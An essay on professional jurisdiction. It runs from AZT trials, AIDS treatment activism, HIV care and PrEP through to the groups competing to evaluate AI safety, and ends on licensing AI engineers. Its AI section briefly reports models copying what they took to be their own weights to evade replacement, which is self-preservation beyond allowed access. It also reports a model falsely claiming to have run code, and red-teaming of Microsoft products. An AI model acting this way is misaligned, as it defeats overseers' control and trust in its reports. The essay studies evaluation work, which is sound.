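Jerome Horwitz, a cancer researcher in Michigan, made AZT in the early 1960s to stop tumour cells from multiplying, but it did nothing for mice with leukaemia. AZT resembles one of the building blocks of DNA, so when HIV copies its genes into DNA, its enzyme can add AZT to the chain in place of the real block. Nothing can attach after the AZT, so the copying stops. Researchers at the National Cancer Institute found in 1985 that the drug blocked the virus in the laboratory, and trials in 19 patients began that summer. The sociologist Steven Epstein reports in *Impure Science* (1996) that the virus stopped multiplying in 15 of them. Some also felt better, but without a comparison group the researchers could not tell whether the drug was the reason.

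The next trial compared AZT with a placebo. According to Pink Sheet, a newsletter on the drug industry, researchers at 12 medical centres enrolled 282 patients between February and June 1986. Of these, 160 had AIDS and 122 had an HIV illness that did not yet meet the definition of AIDS. Margaret Fischl and colleagues published the results in *The efficacy of azidothymidine (AZT) in the treatment of patients with AIDS* (1987). They had randomly assigned 145 patients to AZT and 137 to placebo capsules that looked the same. Patients were to take a dose every four hours for 24 weeks, and in principle neither they nor their doctors knew which capsules they were taking.

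In September 1986 a board monitoring the results concluded that keeping anyone on the placebo would be unethical. By then 19 placebo patients and one AZT patient had died. If the drug did nothing, a difference this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand trials. Infections typical of AIDS had developed in 45 placebo patients and 24 AZT patients.

When the trial stopped early, only 27 patients had completed the 24 weeks, which left much unknown. Helper T cell counts had risen in patients on AZT, but in those with AIDS they were back to their starting level after 12 weeks. *The toxicity of azidothymidine (AZT) in the treatment of patients with AIDS* (1987) reported serious damage to bone marrow, and about a fifth of the AZT patients needed blood transfusions. *When to start antiretroviral treatment?* points out that the trial was also too short to reveal resistance. The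 Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved AZT in March 1987. The drug postponed many deaths but did not come close to stopping the disease. In longer follow-up, summarised in *AZT and AIDS*, 57.6 percent of the original AZT group were alive 21 months after starting treatment.

Many patients objected to the placebo. Researchers could show that AZT saved lives only if enough people in the placebo group died. They had also barred participants from taking other medicines because these might have confused the comparison. Mathilde Krim, a cancer researcher who helped lead the American Foundation for AIDS Research, called the trial "an insult to morality". She argued that researchers could have compared AZT patients with the records of similar patients from earlier years.

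Douglas Richman, one of the investigators, replied that AZT had made no difference to infections for the first six weeks and none to deaths for even longer. He thought that without a placebo group, researchers would probably have discarded it as toxic and useless. D. Bruce Burlington, an FDA official, saw a problem with relying on old records, because doctors had become much better at diagnosing and treating AIDS. These were good scientific reasons for using a placebo, but they gave a patient who might have only months to live little reason to accept one.

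Some patients got round the rules by pooling their capsules with other participants so that everyone would get some AZT. In Miami, patients opened the capsules and tasted them, since AZT was bitter and the placebo sweet. After the manufacturer made the placebo bitter too, patients took their capsules to chemists to analyse. Researchers said that blood tests had found few placebo patients taking AZT. Any sharing would have made the two groups more alike, so it could have hidden part of the drug's benefit but is unlikely to have caused the difference in deaths.

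### Patients who learned the science

In May 1986, John James, a former computer programmer in San Francisco, told readers of his newsletter *AIDS Treatment News* that relying on official experts for information was "a form of group suicide". He thought people without scientific training could learn enough to judge research on treatments. The AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power (ACT UP), a protest group started in New York in 1987, soon had a committee doing this. One of its leaders, Mark Harrington, had studied German critical theory at Harvard and was writing film scripts when he joined. He stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a 50-page glossary for other members.

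In October 1988 more than a thousand demonstrators gathered at the FDA's headquarters in Maryland, some holding mock tombstones. Two weeks later a few activists took a short list of priorities to a meeting with agency officials. The protest had made the officials pay attention, but the activists also had to know the subject. Richman recalled that Harrington's first talk to researchers was so inaccurate that he would have punished a medical student for it, though he came to regard Harrington as an important contributor.

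In *The Construction of Lay Expertise*, Epstein (1995) argues that activists' credibility came partly from technical knowledge and partly from their claim to speak for the people researchers needed as volunteers. A trial fails if too few patients join or if they secretly take other drugs, and activists often knew better than researchers which trials patients would accept. At one New York site, researchers screened 150 people for trials of a new drug, didanosine, and found only three who met the entry rules.

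Researchers wanted trial patients to be as alike as possible because this made the results easier to interpret. Terry Sutton, a San Francisco activist, was going blind from a viral eye infection. Because he had already tried one drug, he could not join a trial of another that might have helped. Many trials also excluded people with raised liver enzymes, which ruled out many haemophiliacs and people who injected drugs. Activists said such rules were unfair. They also said the rules made for poor science, because doctors would eventually give the drugs to the kinds of people researchers had left out.

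Some scientists already agreed with the activists. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein, a Yale physician, had contrasted "fastidious" trials, which use uniform groups to get a clean answer, with "pragmatic" ones, which include the mixture of patients that doctors treat. David Byar, a biostatistician, told researchers that random assignment would keep the comparison valid even if participants took other medicines. Activists therefore joined one side of an existing dispute between segments of the medical world rather than having to invent a rival science, and statisticians could vouch for their arguments.

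Activists also changed their minds. Jim Eigo, another member of the New York group, at first saw no need for placebos, but by 1991 he accepted them where a short trial could answer an important question.

The argument about endpoints, the results by which researchers judge a drug, was harder to settle. Counting deaths gives a clear answer, but slowly. Martin Delaney, who ran a patients' organisation in San Francisco, argued that fewer and fewer people would stay in such a trial for two or three years while newer drugs appeared. He wanted the FDA to accept a rise in the CD4 count, the number of helper T cells in the blood, instead of deaths. The agency's advisers agreed in February 1991. On that basis they recommended didanosine that July by five votes to two, and zalcitabine, for use with AZT, the following April by eight votes to three. Deborah Cotton, a Harvard professor who voted against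 both drugs, feared that doctors would have many drugs and no way of telling which were better.

The first completed trial of didanosine supported the majority, because patients whose CD4 counts had improved also did better clinically. A European trial called Concorde then gave Cotton's side some support. Its researchers had given AZT immediately to 877 people who had HIV but no symptoms, and a placebo to another 872 until they fell ill. In April 1993 they reported that CD4 counts had risen more in the first group, but three-year survival was about the same, at 92 percent in the first group and 93 percent in the second.

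### What activists won

In May 1990 a thousand demonstrators protested at the National Institutes of Health, which paid for most public trials of AIDS drugs. Their main target was the AIDS Clinical Trials Group, the network of researchers who decided which trials to run. Many of these researchers did not want patients at their meetings. Anthony Fauci, who headed the institute responsible for the network, overruled them, opened the meetings, and gave 22 community representatives a regular committee seat each.

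Researchers began to admit a wider range of patients and let them take other medicines during trials. The FDA created a faster form of approval that required companies to keep testing a drug after it went on sale. It is hard to say how much of this the activists caused. Cancer researchers had already been using many of these trial designs, and conservatives had been pressing the FDA for years to loosen its rules. A National Academies chapter on clinical research asks whether AIDS merely accelerated changes that had already begun.

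Researchers still ran the randomised trials, which most activists did not want to replace, and drug companies largely decided which compounds to develop. In 1991 Hoffmann-La Roche postponed the first human trial of a drug that blocked a different step in the virus's reproduction. Activists negotiated with the company, and in early 1993 they resigned from its advisory board and threatened a boycott, but they could not make it move faster. Epstein uses Abbott's idea of advisory rights to describe the activists' position, though their seats on the committees that chose the trials gave them somewhat more than a right to comment.

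Their success also divided the movement. Another sociologist, Gilbert Elbaz, distinguished ACT UP's "lay expert" members, who could argue with virologists, from its "lay lay" members, who could not. The lay experts were mostly white, educated men. Many women and members of ethnic minorities wanted the movement to work on access to health care as well as on new drugs. One group of women in New York proposed a six-month halt to meetings with officials, and much of the committee on treatments soon left to form a separate organisation. A San Francisco activist recalled that when he tried to raise alternative medicine at a national meeting, a leading treatment activist told him to leave the room. Michelle Roland, who had worked on trials, later said she had represented activists rather than people with AIDS.

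Epstein found little evidence that the activists on the committees had simply adopted the researchers' interests, although many came to trust controlled trials more than they had at first. Some distance between these activists and other patients was probably unavoidable, since few patients had the time or education to learn immunology. But there was no scientific reason to leave health insurance off the agenda, and a patient with no technical knowledge could discuss it as well as Harrington.

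### Did the doctor's title matter?

Most people with AIDS never entered a trial and depended on finding a doctor who would treat them, which could be difficult. The Los Angeles Times' *Doctors Shun AIDS Victims* (1988) reported that only 46 percent of 636 doctors in the Sacramento area would treat people with AIDS or HIV, while 35 percent would not. The work therefore went disproportionately to willing doctors, many of them in cities with large gay communities.

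Joseph Sonnabend, the Greenwich Village doctor who had doubted that a single virus caused AIDS, was one of them. In an essay for POZ, a magazine for people with HIV, he recalled that doctors with many AIDS patients had prescribed antibiotics to prevent pneumonia before medical leaders recommended it. The deaths in the AZT trial had therefore puzzled him. Many participants had recently recovered from pneumonia, but he wrote that patients of experienced doctors were unlikely to die within four months of an episode. He thought that if his own patients had been in the placebo group, there might have been no deaths for AZT to prevent.

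Sonnabend relied on his experience with his own patients, which is no substitute for a controlled comparison. Random assignment is still a good reason to believe that AZT helped the people who took it. But the size of the benefit could easily have depended on how well doctors managed the rest of their patients' care, so it is important to know whether some doctors kept their patients alive longer.

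A 1996 study by Mari Kitahata and colleagues in Seattle followed 403 men with AIDS who belonged to one health plan and were treated by 125 primary care doctors. The researchers ranked the doctors by their exposure to AIDS during training and the number of AIDS patients they had treated since. Median survival after diagnosis was 14 months for patients of the least experienced doctors and 26 months for patients of the most experienced. After the researchers adjusted for severity of illness and year of diagnosis, patients of the most experienced doctors had a 31 percent lower risk of death than patients of the least experienced. Among the 244 men diagnosed from 1989 onwards, the risk was 43 percent lower after the researchers also adjusted for CD4 counts.

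These men were not randomly assigned to doctors, and those who took most care of their health may have sought out experienced ones. Differences in insurance can hardly explain the Seattle result, since all the men had the same coverage. They could explain similar results elsewhere, because in a national survey that CancerNetwork reported in the late 1990s, the most experienced doctors had the highest proportion of privately insured patients.

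Experience seems to have remained important after combination treatment arrived. Robert Hogg and colleagues examined deaths among 1,219 patients in British Columbia who began taking three drugs between 1996 and 1999, and CancerNetwork reported that a doctor's experience predicted mortality from HIV there. Experienced doctors' patients may have survived longer partly because of the primary care they received. The Seattle group linked such care to both physician experience and survival in *Primary Care Delivery Is Associated With Greater Physician Experience and Improved Survival* (Kitahata, Van Rompaey and colleagues, 2003).

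None of this shows that patients needed a specialist in infectious diseases. In 2005 Bruce Landon and colleagues compared these specialists with general physicians at American HIV clinics. Generalists who considered themselves HIV experts gave care about as good as the specialists did, and other generalists did less well. Ira Wilson and colleagues added nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who have less training than doctors, to the comparison that year. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants matched both the specialists and the expert generalists on six of eight measures, such as whether patients received the recommended drugs, and did better on the other two, tuberculosis tests and cervical smears. They also did better than the non-expert generalists on six of the eight measures.

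These two studies measured whether clinicians followed good practice, not how long patients lived. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants also worked in clinics with HIV experts nearby, so the results might not hold for those working alone. Still, a clinician's experience with HIV predicted the quality of care better than a medical degree or specialty did.

### Nurses in South Africa

South Africa had millions of people with HIV and far too few doctors to treat them. Ian Sanne and colleagues (2010) tested whether nurses could take over patients' care after a doctor had started treatment. They randomly assigned 812 patients at clinics in Cape Town and Johannesburg to follow-up by a nurse or a doctor. They counted treatment as a failure if a patient died, stopped attending, had serious side effects or still had too much virus in the blood.

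The researchers designed the trial to show that nurses were not much worse than doctors, and they set the acceptable limit in advance at a failure rate 40 percent higher. Over about two years, treatment failed for 48 percent of the nurses' patients and 44 percent of the doctors'. The researchers' best estimate was that the failure rate was 9 percent higher with nurses, with a plausible range from 11 percent lower to 33 percent higher. Nurses therefore passed the test, although the trial could not rule out that they did somewhat worse. Ten of the nurses' patients died, compared with eleven of the doctors'.

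Lara Fairall and colleagues (2012) went further and let nurses start treatment as well. They randomly chose 16 of 31 clinics in the Free State province, trained the nurses there to prescribe, and left the other 15 clinics as they were. They hoped fewer patients would die if they did not have to wait for a doctor, but about 20 percent died in the nurse-led clinics and 19 percent in the others. For patients who had already been on treatment for at least six months, they wanted to show that results in the two groups of clinics were equivalent to within six percentage points. A year later the drugs were controlling the virus in 71 percent of those patients at the nurse-led clinics and 70 percent at the others. The plausible range for the difference, from 2.4 points worse to 4.6 points better at the nurse-led clinics, was within that limit.

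In April 2010, before either trial was published, the government authorised trained nurses to start treatment because it could not expand treatment fast enough with doctors alone. Doctors kept the complicated cases, and nurses followed guidelines that specialists had largely written. Much of the reasoning was routine by then, since most patients needed regular blood tests and one of a few standard drug combinations.

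### The purview paradox

The same kinds of drugs can prevent infection. In 2010 researchers reported a trial of a daily pill in 2,499 men and transgender women who had sex with men. In the group that received the drug, 36 people became infected, compared with 64 in the placebo group. The FDA approved the pill for prevention in 2012, a use that doctors call pre-exposure prophylaxis, or PrEP.

HIV specialists knew the drugs, but their patients already had the virus. The healthy people who might need PrEP saw primary care doctors, many of whom had never prescribed an HIV drug. In discussions with HIV clinicians in Boston, Douglas Krakower and colleagues found that many wanted primary care doctors to provide PrEP. Primary care doctors often thought it was a job for specialists, a mismatch that researchers call the "purview paradox". Andrew Petroll and colleagues later surveyed clinicians in ten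 American cities and found that 64 percent of HIV specialists had prescribed PrEP, compared with 17 percent of primary care clinicians.

Abbott's theory is mainly about groups that want the same work, but here HIV specialists and family doctors were both qualified to prescribe a preventive drug, and each group wanted the other to do it. Virologists had long since established what caused AIDS, patients had seats on the committees that planned trials, and nurses were treating patients across much of southern Africa, but none of this made anyone responsible for prevention. A healthy person who might benefit from the drug had no reason to visit an HIV clinic, and a family doctor who never asked about sex would not know that the person needed it.

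Some governments have turned to pharmacists. A 2019 California law let them supply up to 60 days of PrEP without a doctor's prescription to customers who had recently tested negative for HIV. In a 2022 survey by Lauren Hunter and colleagues, only about one in ten of the state's community pharmacists said their pharmacy did so. Many pharmacies had no reliable way of getting paid for the time it took. A 2024 law raised the limit to 90 days, or longer under certain conditions, and required insurers to cover the pharmacists' services.

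Long-acting injections have changed the work again. In June 2025 the FDA approved lenacapavir, an injection that prevents HIV for six months. In a trial among young women in South Africa and Uganda, none of the 2,134 who received it became infected, compared with 16 of the 1,068 who took a daily pill. Patients don't have to remember a daily pill, but someone has to test them and inject them twice a year. In July 2025 the World Health Organization recommended the drug and said that rapid HIV tests were enough to screen people before they received it, so pharmacies and local clinics could provide it without a specialised laboratory.

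## AI safety evaluation: the groups that claim the work

Several groups want the work of AI safety evaluation, and they disagree about what a test should look for. HIV specialists and family doctors, by contrast, each hoped the other would prescribe PrEP, but both knew what the drug did and how to test for the virus. An evaluation of a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models of its time) usually begins with a worry, such as that the model could help someone break into a company's network. Evaluators turn the worry into tasks, give the model the tools it would need, run each task many times and score the results. They may also play a malicious user who tries to get around the model's safeguards, or study the computations inside the model. Someone, usually the developer, then decides whether to release, restrict or change the model. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini,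 2025) calls model evaluation a "nascent" science.

Nobody needs a licence to evaluate the safety of AI systems. The work is a proto-jurisdiction, much like rainwater management in Denmark, but more groups claim it.

### Testing the model

Machine-learning researchers did much of the early work. They see the problem as ignorance, because even a developer doesn't know what a new model can do until someone tests it. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, pays skilled people to do programming and research tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and estimates the model's "time horizon", which is how long people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Its first report on this measure, in 2025, used 170 tasks that took people from a few seconds to many hours.

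Apollo Research, founded in London, studies what models tend to do. In a 2024 study, its researchers gave models a goal and put them in a simulated workplace with files showing that the developers planned to replace them. In some runs, a model copied what the files described as its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to another server. Transluce, a nonprofit in San Francisco, builds software for searching models' transcripts and inner workings. In 2025, its researchers tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 and found that it often claimed to have done things it could not have done, such as running code on a laptop. Britain and the United States both announced government institutes for this kind of work in 2023. The institutes hire similar people but can also use secret information about weapons and cyberattacks.

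These evaluators rarely fix a model themselves. They give developers and governments findings to act on, and METR has encouraged developers to commit in advance to stronger safeguards if tests reveal certain abilities. Their credentials are mostly published research and industry experience. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. Industry experience helps evaluators design demanding tests, but it gives outsiders a reason to question their independence.

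Some of the sharpest criticism of this research has come from within the British government's institute. In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, most of whom worked there, compared studies of AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. They argued that researchers in both fields had relied on striking anecdotes, used too few control conditions and read human motives into behaviour. An evaluator could fairly reply that one episode is worth reporting if the behaviour is dangerous enough. One episode can support a claim that the behaviour is possible, but it does not help anyone estimate how often it will occur.

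Security testers specify what an attacker wants, knows and can do, then try to carry out the attack themselves, which they call red-teaming. In 2025, Blake Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft reported that in their tests of about 100 of the company's AI products, simple tricks often worked as well as mathematically sophisticated attacks. In one product, the weakness was an outdated video-processing component, an ordinary software flaw that a test of the model alone would have missed. These are a company's claims about its own products, but the examples are specific enough to be useful to other testers.

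Security testers offer a list of weaknesses and, ideally, fixes that they can retest. They also have better-established credentials than machine-learning evaluators. One well-known qualification gives candidates just under 24 hours to break into a set of computers. Testers can prove that a system is vulnerable by breaking in, but their failure to do so may only reflect a lack of time or imagination. Fixes are also less certain than in ordinary software, because after developers train a model to refuse one attack, a slightly different one may still work. The law professor Chinmayi Sharma adds in *Setting a Higher Bar* (2023) that regulators can require red-teaming but would struggle to specify what makes it good rather than perfunctory, since the answer keeps changing.

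### Measurement researchers

Evaluators have to decide what counts as scheming before they can measure how often a model does it. Hanna Wallach and colleagues, many of them at Microsoft Research, argued in a 2025 paper that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem like those social scientists face. Political scientists can't observe democracy directly, and psychologists can't observe intelligence, so both have had to separate the concept they want to measure from the instrument they use to measure it. Wallach and her colleagues adapted a four-level framework from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier.

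A company might want to know how often its model deceives people. The broadest level contains everything people mean by deception, including lies, half-truths and perhaps tactful silence. Researchers then choose an explicit definition, such as an answer to a direct question that contradicts information the model has already received. They use that definition to build an instrument, which might be 500 conversations and a set of scoring rules. The scores are the final level. A low score could mean that the model rarely deceives anyone, or that the definition left out half-truths, or that the conversations gave the model little occasion to lie. Measurement researchers therefore check whether the scores agree with other measures of deception and predict what the model does elsewhere.

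There is good evidence that evaluators need this advice. In 2025, Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 tests of language models and found that only about one in six used a statistical test to compare results. But measurement researchers also need other people's expertise. Their methods help define "dangerous biological knowledge", but someone who has worked in a laboratory has to say which steps are difficult. Measurement researchers would also find it hard to monopolise these methods, since a machine-learning evaluator can read the paper and adopt them. Wallach and her colleagues would probably not mind, because they wanted people with many kinds of expertise to take part in arguments over definitions.

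### Safety engineers, clinicians and social workers

Safety engineers think that even thorough testing of the model leaves out most of what causes accidents. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) bases this argument on the work of Nancy Leveson, an engineer who has studied accidents in automated systems for decades. Leveson defines a hazard as a state of the whole system that will lead to an accident if surrounding conditions are bad enough. The system includes the people who operate the software and the organisations that make the rules for using it. A component can therefore work exactly as its designers intended and still contribute to an accident.

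One of Dobbe's examples is a crash in Florida in May 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing the highway, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had detected the lorry's white side against a bright sky. Federal investigators also found that the car's design had let the driver stop paying attention for long periods. A machine-learning evaluator might respond to the crash by testing the vision software on more pictures of lorries, which would not address that problem. Dobbe concludes that designers should either make sure the car can detect a crossing lorry or allow Autopilot only where a failure to detect one cannot cause a crash.

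Safety engineers reason from a model of how the whole process works. They ask whether the person or software in control has goals that include safety limits, can affect what happens, can observe the results and has an accurate picture of the process. Dobbe applies these conditions to a scandal in the Netherlands, where the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare-benefit fraud using software that scored people for risk. Some families lost their homes. The software used illegitimate information about families, did not factor in how an accusation would affect them, and had no safeguard against wrong accusations. A test of the software's accuracy might have revealed the false accusations, but not how officials would treat a family that protested.

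Safety engineers can point to a long record in aviation and other industries, but their methods work best when designers know what a system is for. The developer of a general-purpose model can't know whether a customer will use it to book holidays or to judge benefit claims, so the boundary of the system is unclear. Analysing each use separately would help with the benefit claims, but less with a criminal who downloads a model and uses it in a way no designer analysed.

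Clinicians and social workers also start from the setting where people use a system, but each profession claims particular kinds of harm. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association in the United States suspended a chatbot that had given dieting advice to people seeking help. Advice to cut calories is unremarkable for many people and might well have passed a general test of health information, but a clinician who treats anorexia would have seen immediately that it was dangerous.

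*Building and Governing AI Systems* (Yoo, Watkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a formal role for clinicians in England. NHS England requires both the makers of health software and the organisations that use it to appoint a Clinical Safety Officer, a senior registered clinician who is accountable for the system's safety documents. AI companies more often ask clinicians for advice and keep control themselves. For HealthBench, a test that OpenAI published in 2025, 262 physicians wrote criteria for judging a model's answers to health questions, but OpenAI designed the test and used one of its other models to score the answers. A medical licence shows that someone can treat patients, but it doesn't show that they can find a rare failure among millions of conversations.

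In a preprint not yet peer-reviewed, Yoo and her colleagues at the University of Michigan's school of social work make a similar claim for social workers. They think social workers know the people whom AI systems affect but are rarely present when a company decides what a system will do, including which data it uses, what score triggers action and who reviews a case. They cite a review of 24 digital mental health tools. Clinicians helped develop 17 of them, but the tools' users were never involved as decision-makers, the highest level of involvement. The review did not count social workers separately, so it is only indirect evidence of their absence.

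Yoo and colleagues' remedy is to put social workers in jobs with the power to decide, such as product manager, the person who chooses which problem a team works on next. Much of their argument is what Abbott called reduction. They equate the way designers learn about users, by watching and interviewing them as they work, with the assessments social workers already make of clients in their surroundings. Social workers have degrees, licences and a code of ethics, and the United States had 221,791 licensed clinical social workers in 2020. But the comparison of skills does not show that teams with social workers build safer systems. Yoo and colleagues accept that social workers would need technical training, and warn that these careers are not secure, because several technology companies cut their ethics and safety teams in 2022 and 2023.

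### Accountants and certification firms

A business that buys an AI system usually has to take the developer's word for how well it works. Accountants present this as a problem of trust, which they have long experience handling. Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* (2025), written by a staff writer at the association that represents American accountants, sets out their case. Carrie Kostelec, who works on AI assurance for the association, says that certified public accountants (CPAs) are "really well positioned to fill that need" because of their credibility and skills. She argues that the same rigorous process works for many subjects. The article's other sources include an executive at EY, one of the four biggest accounting firms, which is developing AI assurance services to sell.

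Accountants reason by comparing evidence with criteria. The article's main example is software that reads job applications. An employer wants to know that the software does not discriminate by race or sex, so an accountant would examine the developer's controls against that risk and sign a report. Accountants already produce similar System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports on whether companies that handle other people's data keep it secure. They also have licences, written standards and rules on independence, which give them advantages over a research nonprofit that has to persuade each reader to trust it.

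The article concedes that other professionals could do the work and that no comprehensive framework exists for choosing what to measure. Danielle Supkis Cheek of Caseware, which sells accounting software, says the developer has to consider its own risks first, and the developer's answer later helps determine the criteria. She calls this "scope negotiation". Because the law in many places restricts the word "assurance", she and her colleagues call their product an "evaluation report".

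The strongest reply to the accountants comes from work on legal liability. *AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024) concludes that "AI testing is not yet a mature science". An accountant can confirm that a company ran the test it described and reported the right score, but if the test does not detect the danger, the signed report will be accurate and still misleading about that danger. Accountants answer that their rules require relevant expertise on the team, and the EY executive, Richard Jackson, describes an auditor and a technology specialist working side by side. That would help, but the specialist would supply the judgement about the model, much as an engineer may inspect the boiler when an accountant signs the emissions report.

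Checking that a company did what it said still has some value, because machine-learning evaluators usually depend on the developer to provide the right version of a model and describe its safeguards honestly. Auditors are trained in this checking and few researchers are, although Enron's auditors failed badly at it.

Certification firms compete with accountants here, as they do over emissions reports, and make a similar case. In September 2026, leading AI companies agreed in an accord with the White House to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Avani Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, which sells AI assurance. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) claims that the accord has a serious gap because it does not define who is qualified or what independence requires. If a firm helps design a developer's controls and then reviews them, for instance, readers have good reason to doubt its report.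 She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent checks on assessors' work, with accreditation where appropriate.

Firms like Schellman could meet such requirements more easily than a small group of researchers, so Desai's argument is boundary work as well as sensible advice. But she also limits her own side's claim, writing that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, that assurance professionals know how to examine controls, and that neither background "automatically qualifies someone to assess every aspect of an AI system".

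### Do they want the same job?

Maryland has hired the AI company Anthropic to provide an assistant that will help residents apply for food assistance, medical insurance and other benefits, and help caseworkers check applicants' documents. Each group would want different facts about this assistant, just as the minister, the magistrate and the physician did about the drunk man on the pavement. A machine-learning evaluator would ask what the underlying model can do with access to other software. A security tester would try to extract another applicant's records, and a measurement researcher would ask what the state means by a "correct" answer. A safety engineer would ask what happens when a hurried caseworker accepts a wrong answer. A social worker might ask whether a homeless applicant could use the system at all, while an accountant would check whether the state and the company had followed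 their own procedures.

| Group | The problem, as the group sees it | Main evidence | What it offers | Credentials | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning evaluators | Nobody knows what a new model can do or tends to do | Results on set tasks, transcripts | Findings that developers can act on | Published research, experience at AI companies | Behaviour in a test may not predict behaviour elsewhere |
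| Security testers | Someone will attack or misuse the system | Successful attacks | Fixes and further tests | Practical examinations, flaws already found | A failed attack proves little |
| Measurement researchers | Tests often measure something nobody has clearly defined | Checks on definitions and scores | Better-designed tests | Research training | Others must say which abilities are dangerous |
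| Safety engineers | Accidents arise from the whole system | Analysis of people, software and rules | Limits on design and use | Record in aviation and other industries | A general-purpose model has no fixed use |
| Clinicians and social workers | The builders do not know the people they may harm | Clinical judgement and casework | A say in design and approval | Professional licences | Little training in testing software |
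| Accountants | Buyers cannot rely on a company's own claims | Records compared with agreed criteria | A signed report | Licences, standards, rules on independence | Nobody has agreed on the criteria |
| Certification firms | Nobody has defined who is a qualified assessor | Company practices compared with a published standard | A certificate | Accreditation | They would profit from the rules they propose |

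Most of these are different tasks, and a thorough evaluation of the Maryland assistant would need nearly all of them. The groups also depend on one another, as the Danish engineers and landscape architects did. Accountants need someone else to design a test before they can check whether a company ran it properly. Machine-learning evaluators need clinicians to say which answers would hurt a patient.

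The groups do compete over who reaches the overall conclusion. A minister or company director who wants to know whether a system is safe enough will not read seven reports, so whoever writes the summary can decide how much weight to give the others' findings. A developer that has promised an outside assessment may also choose only one kind. Desai points out that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. One might pay for months of attempts to make its model misbehave, and the other for a review of its paperwork.

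### What counts as AI safety

Whether a group seems qualified depends partly on what people mean by "AI safety". Harding and Kirk-Giannini, both philosophers, propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI systems. They think most researchers in the field would accept this definition, but argue that many speak as though the field dealt mainly with catastrophes that future systems might cause, or were a branch of safety engineering. Research on bias, privacy and misinformation then seems marginal, even though it also aims to prevent harm.

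Harding and Kirk-Giannini care about the label "AI safety" because it affects who receives funding and whom governments consult as experts. Suppose a social worker discovers that a benefits assistant gives disabled applicants bad advice. If AI safety means preventing catastrophe, her expertise falls outside it, and governments would most obviously consult machine-learning evaluators and specialists in weapons or cyberattacks. Under the broader definition, they should consult her as well.

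In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The American institute dropped "safety" from its name that June. Staff who could test whether AI would help with cyberattacks or weapons still clearly had work at the British institute, but researchers who studied unfair treatment had lost one of the few public bodies that might have used their findings. In Gusfield's terms, ownership of the problem had shifted, which required no new evidence about AI.

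There is a reasonable case for the narrow meaning. A catastrophe might be impossible to reverse, and researchers in a field that covers every harm from AI may neglect dangers that have not yet happened in favour of harms that already have visible victims. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that people should judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits, and that researchers on social harms and on catastrophes should work together more closely. This is a good reason not to exclude anyone because of a label. But their definition sorts research by its aim, so a badly designed test counts as AI safety research if its designers meant to prevent harm. The definition makes more groups eligible to take part without helping a government decide which of them can test a model for a particular danger.

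Accountants can mostly avoid this dispute because they offer to check a system against criteria that other people choose. This makes their services useful to both sides, but someone else still has to make the hardest decision, which is what the criteria should be.

### Licences for AI engineers

Sharma proposes licensing the people who build AI systems, an idea she develops in a longer article in the *Washington University Law Review* (2025). In it, she blames harmful AI on engineers who do not know how to build better systems or whose employers tell them not to. Her first example is COVID-19, for which developers produced hundreds of AI diagnosis and prediction tools within months. Some hospitals used them on patients. A review of 62 models found none fit for clinical use, because of basic errors in data and method.

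Under Sharma's plan, engineers would need approved training and a licence to build commercial AI products. A federal board would set technical and ethical standards, investigate complaints and suspend or revoke licences. People harmed by an engineer's poor work could also sue for malpractice. She thinks this would protect conscientious engineers as well as the public. A manager would find it harder to insist on a deadline if an engineer could lose her licence for meeting it.

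She takes seriously the danger that a licensed profession will protect itself. American cosmetologists need, on average, ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians, and medical boards have often been slow to discipline doctors. She suggests drawing half of the AI board's members from outside the profession, and perhaps leaving enforcement to a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission.

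A common objection is that software engineers have no settled standards for a board to enforce. *Software as a Profession* (Choi, 2020) provides much of the evidence. Choi begins with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. It is much harder to say whether the developers were careless than whether the software failed, because lawyers have never agreed on what "reasonable care" in writing software would be. Choi traces this to the nature of software. A steel beam that holds one tonne will also hold half a tonne, but a program can work with one input and fail with a nearly identical one, and nobody can test every path through a large program.

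Sharma replies that medicine, law and accounting are partly arts too, and their members still enforce standards. In her 2023 article she adds that AI engineers already have some standards to start from, including elementary statistics, tests for bias and red-teaming. Even crude rules could forbid the worst practices. She cites the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, and the years of expert work behind it, as a model of what the field might eventually produce. The example is less reassuring than she intends, because a professional standard can also give authority to a mistake. Psychiatrists kept homosexuality in earlier editions of the manual despite the evidence against calling it an illness.

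Choi thinks the lack of a settled standard is a reason to treat software developers as professionals in malpractice cases. A jury would then ask whether a developer had followed the customary practice of competent colleagues, instead of deciding for itself what was reasonable. Choi would apply this rule where real uncertainty in the field makes bad results unavoidable and society needs the work anyway. He expects such lawsuits to push developers to work out what their customs are. He does not think developers need licences first, although American courts have often cited the absence of licensing when refusing to treat them as professionals.

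Choi is more doubtful about people who build AI models. Sharma attributes this doubt to the field's newness and its lack of agreed standards, but Choi makes only the first point. In his 2024 article, he argues that experts may find it easier to agree on standards for AI modelling than for ordinary software, because modellers make fewer design choices by hand and have more ways to measure errors. He also thinks society does not yet depend on AI as it does on software. For now, he would make those responsible for an AI system pay for the harm it causes, however careful they were. As AI becomes essential, courts could use the malpractice rule for matters of judgement and the ordinary negligence rule where experts agree.

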